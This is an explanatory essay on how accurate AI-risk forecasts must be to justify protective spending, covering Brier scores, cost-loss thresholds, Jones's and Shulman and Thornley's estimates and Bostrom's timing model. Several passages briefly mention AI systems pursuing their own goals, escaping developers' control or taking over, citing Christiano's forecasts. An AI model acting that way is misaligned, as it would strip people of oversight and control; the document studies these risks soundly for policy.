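# How accurate forecasts must be to justify acting on long-term AI risk

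## What is being forecast, and what counts as accurate

Forecasts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how likely AI is to cause harm on the scale of a whole civilization, usually as a probability. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders use them to decide how much to spend on protection and what rules to make. Most of these forecasts concern events that have never happened, so nobody has been able to check them against a record.

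Suppose a government has to decide whether to fund safety research, inspectors for the largest AI developers, and emergency plans. It asks its advisers how likely an AI catastrophe is this century. Some say 0.1%, and others say 25%.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them argue for eight weeks. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median "skeptic" initially put the risk from AI at 0.10%, and the median "concerned" participant put it at 25%. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting contests, and everyone in the concerned group was a specialist. By the end the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute even that much change to the arguments. One skeptic thought the gap hardly mattered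 for policy, since a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance. That could be true of some programs and false of others, and to tell which, the government has to know exactly what is being forecast.

### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers very different events. For its standing panel of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel gives a 5% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100. Estimates are much higher for less severe events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 there would be an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion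 of damage.

An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers. The 2023 project counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a world population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and perhaps live well but lose any real influence over civilization's direction. Under either definition, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors recovered. The paper's broader definition also includes a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, which the panel's question about deaths would not cover.

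The review article *Extinction of the human species* names three ways AI could do such damage. People could use AI to wage more destructive war. AI could advance dangerous sciences, such as biology, faster than anyone can govern them. Or developers could lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to plan and act at or above human level across most fields. The review links this last route most directly to extinction.

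Steering an outcome here means acting to change its probability. A government can make catastrophe less likely if it picks the right program, but it cannot ensure that no catastrophe happens.

### Capability, harm and effect

Even forecasts of whether and when a capability will arrive can have several targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. Productivity across American manufacturing, for example, rose only two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In one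 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

A hazard forecast gives the probability of a harmful event, such as an AI catastrophe by a given date. People who agree about capability can still disagree widely about hazard. In the 2023 project, the skeptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. Part of this disagreement was about a stronger kind of capability. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The rest was about whether AI systems would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it is to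 kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

An effect forecast predicts how much, and in which direction, an action would change the probability of harm. The government needs this kind of forecast most and is least likely to get it. Sarma and colleagues think policymakers have neglected forecasts partly because someone who learns that an event has a 20% chance still has little idea whether a given action would change that chance. Even if the government knew for certain that the risk was 20%, it would not know whether its program would lower the risk to 19% or raise it to 21%.

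Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one thing if another happens, don't necessarily get around this, because they don't show whether one causes the other. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of an election (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). A bad economy may be more likely if the Democrats win merely because a bad economy makes voters turn to them, which doesn't show that voting for them harms the economy.

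The same problem affects the AI figures. The median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and at 2% if it is slow. The eight-point difference may not show how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because the risk may depend on why progress is slow. The panel's forecasts may be accurate for a world in which progress stalls because the methods stopped working, but badly off for one in which a single country slows its own companies by law while its rivals carry on. Alexander reports a possible remedy, which is to condition on many other variables at once and change only the action. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI forecasters. He knows of no study of how well this works.

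An effect forecast is even harder to score, because people can see what happened after a law passed but not what would have happened without it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulations. It pauses a simulated epidemic, runs it forward 1,000 times with a vaccination campaign and 1,000 times without one, and compares AI models' forecasts with the results.

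A related weakness of hazard forecasts is that people react to them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to bring in distancing or vaccination, which prevents many of the cases. The forecast then looks inaccurate because officials acted on it. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each possible response, but events will only test the forecast for the response that officials choose.

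### Calibration, discrimination and skill

Accuracy has more than one part, and an invented example can separate them. A river floods in two springs out of ten. Deep snow lay in the hills before four of the ten, including both that flooded. Three forecasters each give a probability of flood every year. Anna knows only that the river floods about one year in five, so she always says 20%. Ben and Clara look at the snow.

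The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

A perfect score is zero, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Anna misses by 0.8 in the two flood years and by 0.2 in the eight dry years, so her score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16.

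| Forecaster | After deep snow (4 springs, 2 floods) | Other springs (6, no floods) | Brier score | Skill against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Clara | 90% | 40% | 0.26 | −0.625 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Anna is perfectly calibrated: she gave a 20% chance of flooding in each of ten years, and the river flooded in two of them. But her forecast is the same every year, so it can't help a town decide each spring whether to put up barriers. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Ben has both calibration and discrimination. Clara discriminates exactly as well as Ben, but her probabilities are far too high, and a town that acted on them as stated would do worse than if it had listened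 to Anna.

Skill is accuracy beyond that of a simple baseline, such as the event's past frequency (the base rate) or a continued trend. The last column of the table gives one common measure, the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. A forecaster who matches the baseline gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Weather services use the normal climate for the place and season as the baseline. Richardson reports in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that the European weather center's nine- or ten-day forecasts are now as good as its four- or five-day forecasts were in the late 1990s.

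All of this gets harder when the event is rare. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 1% a hundred times should expect one event but has a 37% chance of seeing none, so it is hard to distinguish a true 1% from a true 0.1% even with a hundred results. Simulation helps here too, because replays can be used to estimate the true chance. Lee and colleagues asked 24 AI models about rare events in a city-building game. Replays put the average chance at 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some of that excess arises because the researchers chose questions about events that had proved rare, and any forecaster who cannot tell exactly which events are rare will come out too high on such a set. But more capable models overestimated by less, so selection doesn't explain all of the excess.

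AI catastrophe has no series of past cases to average over. It also has no agreed base rate to use as a baseline, and proposing one means taking a position on which past events AI resembles.

### Credence and expected value

Anna's 20% is a frequency that anyone can count, while the concerned group's 20% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. One can hold a credence about an event that will happen once or never. Some analysts doubt that a single number can express what we believe about AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, attributes the uncertainty mostly to ignorance and only slightly to randomness. This is one reason other writers call AI risk a case of deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities.

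People who do use a single number generally use it to calculate the expected value of a choice, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With a world population of about eight billion, a catastrophe that just meets the panel's definition would kill 800 million people. At the panel's 5%, the expected loss is 40 million lives. A program that lowered the chance to 4.9% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and one that raised it to 5.1% would lose as many. The 40 million comes from the hazard forecast, but the case for the program depends on the change of a tenth of a percentage point, which requires an effect forecast.

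### What "long-horizon" covers

Writers on forecasting usually call a forecast long-range or long-horizon when it looks ahead ten years or more, though they have no agreed cutoff. Most of the forecasts given so far meet that definition, since they are for 2050 or 2100. Some forecasters now expect serious danger much sooner. Sarma and colleagues note that credible people, including leaders of the main AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years.

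In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. Pressed for a number, he offered "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible (Wells (2026), *Driverless*). Days later, in an interview, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). The institute's panel gave 0.3% to an AI catastrophe by 2030, but that question was about mass death, which a takeover need not involve.

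If Christiano is right about the timing, the main problem is no longer how far ahead forecasters have to look. They do well on many questions three years out, but only where similar things have happened before and where they regularly find out how wrong they were. Forecasts of AI takeover have neither advantage, whether they are for 2029 or 2100.

Reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Imagine someone in 2023 who thought the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% equally likely to be the right figure. The skeptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group 80%, so it would favor the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1. After 77 years, this person's confidence in the skeptics' figure would have risen from 50% to about 56%. Christiano's forecast of 50% over three years is bolder, so three years without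 the predicted outcome would be stronger evidence. Someone who began evenly split between his figure and practically no risk would end at two-to-one odds against his. But his figure assumes that development continues at full speed, and if governments slow it, as he hopes, nobody will ever be able to score the forecast.

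## The probability at which protection is worth its cost

A government can act sensibly on a forecast that nobody will ever score, because it only needs to know whether the probability is high enough for protection to be worth its cost. Meteorologists have a simple rule for this, which Palmer and Richardson (2014) set out in *Decisions, decisions…!* for users of European weather forecasts.

Suppose a storm would cause a loss L, and paying C in advance would prevent it. Someone who pays is out C whether or not the storm comes. Someone who doesn't pay loses L with probability *p*, which is an expected loss of *p* × L. So protection has the higher expected value when

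*p* × L > C, or equivalently *p* > C/L

The action threshold is C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%, so someone who faces an 11% chance of the loss and someone who faces a 90% chance should both pay for protection.

The rule can change which forecaster is worth listening to. Suppose a flood in the river town does $100,000 of damage and barriers cost $45,000 each time they are used, so the threshold is 45%. Anna always says 20%, so a town that follows her never puts up the barriers and pays $200,000 for two floods in ten years. Ben's forecast passes 45% only after deep snow, so a town that follows him puts up the barriers four times, for $180,000. Clara had the worst Brier score of the three, but her forecast also passes 45% only after deep snow, so a town that follows her puts up the barriers in the same four years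 and also pays $180,000.

If the barriers cost $30,000 instead, the threshold falls to 30%, and Clara's 40% in the other springs is now above it. Her town puts up barriers every year at a total cost of $300,000, compared with $120,000 for Ben's town and $200,000 for Anna's. Clara's overestimates did no harm while they were still below the threshold. A forecast only has to be accurate enough to show which side of the threshold the probability is on.

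A forecast's value depends on who uses it. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) proposes scoring epidemic models by what a decision-maker would spend when acting on them, compared with acting on historical frequencies. The score depends on the decision-maker's ratio of cost to loss, so the same model could be more useful than historical frequencies to one hospital and less useful to another.

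### Protection that only partly works

The town's barriers stop the flood completely. A program of AI safety research or inspections would remove only part of the risk. Call that fraction the program's effectiveness, *e*. With the program, the expected bill is C plus the loss that remains, (1 − *e*) × *p* × L. Without it, the bill is *p* × L. The program is worth its cost when

*p* > C/(*e*L)

Halving the effectiveness doubles the threshold. If *e* is smaller than C/L, the threshold is above 100%, and no forecast could justify the program.

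When protection costs far less than the loss it would prevent, it can be worth buying even at a very low probability. In *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*, Grumm, a forecaster at the US National Weather Service, describes an institution in central Pennsylvania that faced a forecast of three to five inches of overnight snow in December 2008. If the snow blocked its roads and parking lots, it would have to close, at a cost of more than $1 million. Overtime for snow-clearing crews would cost $3,000 to $4,000. That was about 0.4% of the cost of closing, so the overtime was worth paying if the probability of having to close without it was above about 0.4%.

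The forecast gave about a 40% chance of more than three inches, if everything fell as snow. About one inch fell, and the forecaster felt he had failed, but Grumm argues that the forecast was good for this user. One closure costs as much as 250 nights of overtime, so overtime is worth paying for when the chance of more than three inches is above 0.4%. The stated chance was a hundred times that threshold, so the advice would have been right even if the forecaster had exaggerated the chance twentyfold. It would also have been right if the crews could keep the place open on only half of such nights, which would raise the threshold to 0.8%.

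### A hundred dollars a person

Applying the rule to AI requires putting a price on lives, which American agencies do routinely. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that agencies ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or infer it from what people pay for bike helmets and what extra wages they accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Agencies use a figure close to $10 million.

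Suppose the US government spends $100 per person, or about $33 billion, on reducing AI risk, and that the catastrophe would kill everyone. The loss is $10 million per person, so C/L is 0.001%. If the program removes 1% of the risk, the action threshold is 0.1%, and if it removes 0.1%, the threshold is 1%. The table compares a range of thresholds with the final medians from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, treating the existential catastrophes in that project as killing everyone.

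| Share of the risk removed | Action threshold | Skeptics (0.12%) | Concerned group (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | Pay | Pay |
| 1% | 0.1% | Pay | Pay |
| 0.1% | 1% | Don't pay | Pay |
| 0.01% | 10% | Don't pay | Pay |
| 0.001% | 100% | Don't pay | Don't pay |

The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of more than 150, but for many programs they lead to the same decision. If the $100 removes more than about 0.8% of the risk, both groups should want to spend it, and if it removes less than 0.005%, neither should. Their disagreement matters only for programs in between. The skeptic who thought a 1% risk and a 25% risk call for the same response was right about the programs in the table's first three rows but wrong about the fourth.

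This program is worth its cost only if the product of *p* and *e* exceeds one in 100,000. A tenfold error in the estimate of effectiveness therefore matters as much as a tenfold error in the estimate of the hazard. Establishing that the risk is 1% rather than 10% is of little use if the claim that the program removes a hundredth of it is only a guess.

The thresholds also depend on the size of the catastrophe. If it kills a tenth of humanity, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, each person's expected loss is $1 million and every threshold in the table is ten times higher. A forecast up to 2100 covers decades that a program lasting a few years may hardly affect, so the estimate of *e* has to allow for the difference in periods.

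### How much to spend in all

The rule determines whether a program of fixed size is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large the program should be. He starts with the United States' response to Covid-19. The country gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

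In his model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing the risk for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Half of it can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. If X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^X)

Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and each further dollar lowers it by less. The calculation values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

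Under these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| 80% of the risk can be removed | 20.8% |
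| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |

The best share of GDP to spend doesn't always rise as spending becomes more effective. If a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable part of the risk instead of half, the best share falls because less money is needed. But Jones calculates that the best amount would be zero if spending were five times less effective than he assumes, or if the risk were 0.1%. In his 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

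These shares look far too high given Jones's own inputs. He puts GDP per person at about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The cost is therefore about four times the benefit. The error seems to be in the units, because the equation for the best share counts the effect of ten years of spending but compares the benefit with only one year's income.

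If the same model includes the cost of all ten years, no spending is worthwhile unless the risk is above about 2.4%. At Jones's 1%, the best amount is zero. At 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that he cites, it is about 8% of GDP a year. If money is ten times as effective as he assumes, the best amount at a 1% risk rises from zero to about 2% of GDP a year, which can be hundreds of billions of dollars.

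Jones treats the exact figures as rough. He told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now." In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is about $3,000 per American. To be worth that cost, the spending would have to lower each person's chance of death by 0.03 percentage points, or remove 3% of a 1% risk. That is a much smaller reduction than spending 15.8% of GDP would require, but Jones has no forecast of whether any available program would achieve it.

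Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned the same point when he discussed the paper at a conference. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he praises Jones for taking on an important question with so little data, but doubts the comparison with Covid. The pandemic's deaths were visible and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas it isn't clear what spending on AI risk would buy. He suggests another comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He also lists biases that could distort the surveys of AI researchers, such as overconfidence and sensitivity to how a question is framed.

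Lashkari's most damaging objection is that spending on safety may be inseparable from decisions about AI itself. Jones treats AI's growth as given and safety spending as a separate choice, but most real proposals would also slow AI development or change its direction. The cost C then includes any benefits of AI lost as a result, which can be much larger than the program's budget.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

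Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion like Jones's without modelling the whole economy. They consider a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and put the chance of one over the decade at about 1.85%, based on published estimates, mostly those of the philosopher Toby Ord. They think the package would lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

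They then use cautious figures throughout. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost. With the figures they consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

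Shulman and Thornley say that their risk estimates "need not be perfectly accurate", since it is often enough that a risk exceeds some low value. This threshold argument is sound, but on the cautious figures the package breaks even at a risk reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so the assumed reduction of 0.1 leaves little room for error. They support the hazard estimates with several pages of evidence, but support the 0.1 mainly with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They find this plausible and call it a low bar. The evidence for the hazard estimates gives a reader who doesn't share that intuition little reason to accept the 0.1.

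The AI part of the package is much easier to justify on its own, because it costs at most $10 billion. On the cautious valuation, it has to lower the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% per decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk. On the skeptics' figure of 0.12% by 2100, the risk is about 0.016% per decade, and the same money would have to remove about a tenth of it.

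Most of the $400 billion would go to pandemic measures, which can be justified without speculative forecasts. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 comes about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. There is no such record for AI, so the case for spending on it depends more on judgment.

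The same method can also show that a program isn't worth its cost. Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied it to American spending on domestic security in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*. They found no official estimate of how likely a terrorist attack was, so they calculated how many attacks the extra spending would have to stop to pay for itself. It would have to stop 167 attacks a year, or nearly one every two days, that would each have done $1 billion of damage. Even without a precise forecast of terrorism, it is clear that the true number was lower. The method suits AI too, since people who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is above or below the break-even figure.

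### Better than nothing, or better than the alternatives

A program that passes the action threshold is better than doing nothing, but a funder with a limited budget also has to ask whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. To help answer this, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written some years earlier for a charity evaluator, sets prices for reducing existential risk by one basis point, or one hundredth of a percentage point. These prices account for both hazard and effectiveness because they depend on how much risk the money removes.

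He proposes three prices. Funders should eagerly pay about $5.4 million or less per basis point, because at that price all donors concerned with existential risk could together bring the risk to zero with their $3 billion to $15 billion. They should refuse to pay more than about $3 billion per basis point. He bases this ceiling on an imagined effort, many times the size of the Manhattan Project, that removes the risk entirely, and argues that anything less efficient could not solve the problem even if all of humanity joined in. The third price, between these two, is the cost of reducing risk by training and paying more technical AI safety researchers. If a project costs more than that per basis point, the funder might as well pay for researchers instead.

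The benchmark is very uncertain. His estimate ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. Much of that range comes from his uncertainty about how much the AI safety community has reduced existential risk so far. He puts the reduction between 0.01% and 2%. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, a ratio about as large as the one between the concerned group's and the skeptics' estimates of the hazard.

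NunoSempere's ceiling is far below what a government would pay by the ordinary rule. If the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $10 million each, reducing extinction risk by a basis point is worth $330 billion to them. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion per basis point, so it passes the government's test but far exceeds NunoSempere's ceiling, which takes cheaper alternatives into account. In his analogy, a good pair of headphones may be worth $6,000 to him, but he shouldn't pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a government that could fund either the whole package or only its cheapest parts should start with the cheapest parts, even though the whole package is better than doing nothing.

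### When protection costs lives or forgoes AI's benefits

The costs considered so far have been sums of money that are small next to the loss, but protection can also cause deaths. Mueller and Stewart note that fear of flying and tedious airport screening led Americans to drive instead, which resulted in 2,300 more traffic deaths by the end of 2003. C should include such deaths, valued at the same amount per life as the deaths the program is meant to prevent.

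If protection could itself bring on a catastrophe, a low budget is no comfort. Let *q* be the probability that the program causes a disaster as bad as the one it aims to prevent. It is then worth its cost only if

*e* × *p* − *q* > C/L

A $100 program that removes 1% of a 1% risk of catastrophe lowers that risk by one in 10,000. If the program also has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance by provoking a war, the $100 buys no net reduction in risk.

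The largest cost of some proposals is the good that AI would have done. Bostrom (2026) works through an extreme case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which the only choices are to launch an AI far more capable than humans now or never. He considers only people already alive. Without superintelligence they live another 40 years on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone, *x*, satisfies

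(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. Even the concerned group's 20% falls far short of the threshold for never launching.

The 97% cut-off depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom acknowledges that the choice between now and never is artificial. When he adds the option of waiting while safety research makes progress, some delay is often best, usually a few years at most. He warns, though, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

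The threshold can depend as much on attitudes to risk as on the facts. In his 2025 slides Jones describes an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of income is worth the same to people however rich they are, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income matters less the richer they get, as many economists assume, the limit drops to 2% or below. If the AI also halves death rates, the limit rises to about 25%, even under this second assumption. Someone who was sure that the risk was 5% would still need to decide how much they value wealth and longer life before they knew whether to build this AI.

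Most proposals would require giving up much less than AI as a whole. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI developer that moves computing power from its customers to safety research over the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top experts. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had, or about two months' worth. In the model, this lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. These results depend on judgments about how quickly safety research works, so they aren't evidence that it works that well. Gan also asks whether the computing power should come from customers or from the developer's own research on stronger models. The condition that decides this is the same at both levels of risk, so a regulator wouldn't need to know which risk forecast was right to make that choice.

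### Whether future generations count

Counting future generations increases L and so lowers the threshold. In one version of his model, Jones adds a single future generation the size of today's population and values each member at twice an average living American, because they have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the loss and cuts the threshold to a third. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, the loss becomes so large that almost any amount of spending is justified to reduce the risk slightly. Decisions then depend on tiny probabilities, for which people have the least evidence.

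Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments can't follow the argument that far. It would require heavy taxes, cuts to pensions and medical care, and very cautious regulation of new technology, and voters would remove any government that tried it. They also think going that far is unnecessary, because about 80% of the benefit of their package, or some $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, and that alone exceeds the cost.

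In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a risk of extinction makes people more impatient, since they may not be around to enjoy what they save for. The greater the risk, the less they gain by investing in the future, including in preventing extinction. L therefore shrinks as *p* rises, which works against the cost-loss rule's implication that a greater hazard always strengthens the case for protection. This effect matters most when a program would leave most of the danger in place.

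The benefit to people alive today is often enough to justify a cheap program, whatever value we place on future people. But the case for delaying superintelligence by decades can depend entirely on that value. Bostrom's calculation leaves future people out, and he notes that his own earlier work found that very long delays could be best if future people count and delay makes extinction less likely. Two people could therefore agree that the risk is 20% and still disagree about the delay, because 20% is far below one person's threshold and far above the other's.

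## When a better forecast changes the decision

Neither person would change their mind about the delay if a forecast moved the 20% to 15% or 30%. Information has value for a decision only if at least one possible answer would change the choice. That value is the expected gain from choosing after learning the answer rather than before.

If the river town's barriers cost $30,000 each time they go up, relying on the base rate costs the town $200,000 over ten years and following Ben's forecast costs $120,000, so his imperfect information is worth $80,000. If the town knew in advance which years would flood, it would put the barriers up only twice, for $60,000, so the value of perfect information is $140,000.

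Now suppose the barriers cost $60,000, which makes the new threshold 60%. Ben's forecast is as accurate as before, but it is now worth nothing to the town. He never gives a probability above 50%, so the town would leave the barriers in storage whatever he said.

Even a perfect forecast is also never worth more than the cost of the protection it concerns. Someone who would protect anyway can save at most that cost, and someone who would not protect must already expect to lose less than that. For the program that costs $100 per American and removes 1% of AI risk, the limit is about $33 billion. A government that accepted the concerned group's 20% estimate would value perfect foresight at $80 a person, because it would have an 80% chance of learning that it didn't need the program. The foresight would save money but no lives, since the government would have paid for the program anyway. A forecast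 could be worth much more if it led the government to consider a larger program.

### Who gains from a warning

Meteorologists express what a forecast is worth as a share of what a perfect one would be worth, and call this its relative economic value. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it for a forecast that either gives a warning or doesn't. The calculation needs four numbers:

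- the base rate *b*, which is how often the event happens
- the hit rate H, which is the share of events that come after a warning
- the false alarm rate F, which is the share of uneventful days that have a warning
- the user's ratio of cost to loss, *r* = C/L

A user with no forecast either always protects, at an average expense of *r*, or never does, at an average expense of *b*, where both are fractions of the loss L. The cheaper of these is min(*r*, *b*). With a perfect forecast the user pays only when the event is coming, so the expense is *rb*. With the real forecast it is

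*r* × [H*b* + F(1 − *b*)] + (1 − H)*b*

The first part pays for protection after every warning, and the second is the loss from events that came without one. The relative economic value V is the saving from the real forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one:

V = [min(*r*, *b*) − F*r*(1 − *b*) + H*b*(1 − *r*) − *b*] / [min(*r*, *b*) − *rb*]

A perfect forecast has a V of 1, and a forecast no better than the base rate has a V of 0. When *r* equals *b*, the top line becomes *b*(1 − *b*)(H − F) and the bottom line *b*(1 − *b*), so V is H − F. This is the highest V any user can get from the forecast. Users with this *r* have the most to gain because always protecting and never protecting cost them the same, so the base rate doesn't help them choose.

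Suppose storms come on 5% of days and each does $10,000 of damage to anyone unprotected. Warnings come before 60% of storms, and on 10% of the days without storms. In 1,000 days there are 50 storms, 30 with a warning and 20 without. There are also 95 false alarms, for a total of 125 warnings. The table gives total expenses for five users who pay different amounts for protection.

| Cost of protection per day (C/L) | Always protect | Never protect | Follow the warnings | Perfect forecast | V |
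|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (1%) | $100,000 | $500,000 | $212,500 | $5,000 | −1.18 |
| $300 (3%) | $300,000 | $500,000 | $237,500 | $15,000 | 0.22 |
| $500 (5%) | $500,000 | $500,000 | $262,500 | $25,000 | 0.50 |
| $1,000 (10%) | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $325,000 | $50,000 | 0.39 |
| $3,000 (30%) | $3,000,000 | $500,000 | $575,000 | $150,000 | −0.21 |

The warnings help only users whose C/L is between about 2.3% and 24%. A storm follows 30 of the 125 warnings, or 24%, so anyone with a C/L above 24% shouldn't protect even after a warning. Storms come on 20 of the 875 days without a warning, or 2.3%, so anyone with a C/L below that should protect even on those days. Users outside this range should ignore the warnings and do the same thing every day. The negative values in the table show how much worse off they would be if they followed the warnings.

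The user in the first row should protect every day, even without a skilled forecast, because the base rate is five times the threshold. This user would need a very good forecast to justify going without protection. If false alarms stayed at 10%, the warnings would have to catch at least 83% of storms before the user could safely skip protection on days without a warning. If C/L were 0.1%, they would have to catch more than 98%.

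British road crews were in nearly this position in the winter of 1995–96. *Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a tutorial for the forecast-checking software `scores`, uses data Thornes collected on one stretch of motorway. Gritting cost £20,000 a night, and frost on an untreated road cost £160,000, so C/L was 12.5%. Over 77 nights the forecasters predicted 29 of the 33 frosts and gave six false alarms. The crews got only 23% of the value of a perfect forecast, even though H − F was as high as 74%. Following the forecasts cost £1.34 million, compared with £1.54 million for gritting every night. Nearly half of the cost of following the forecasts came from the four missed frosts. With two more misses, gritting every night would have been cheaper.

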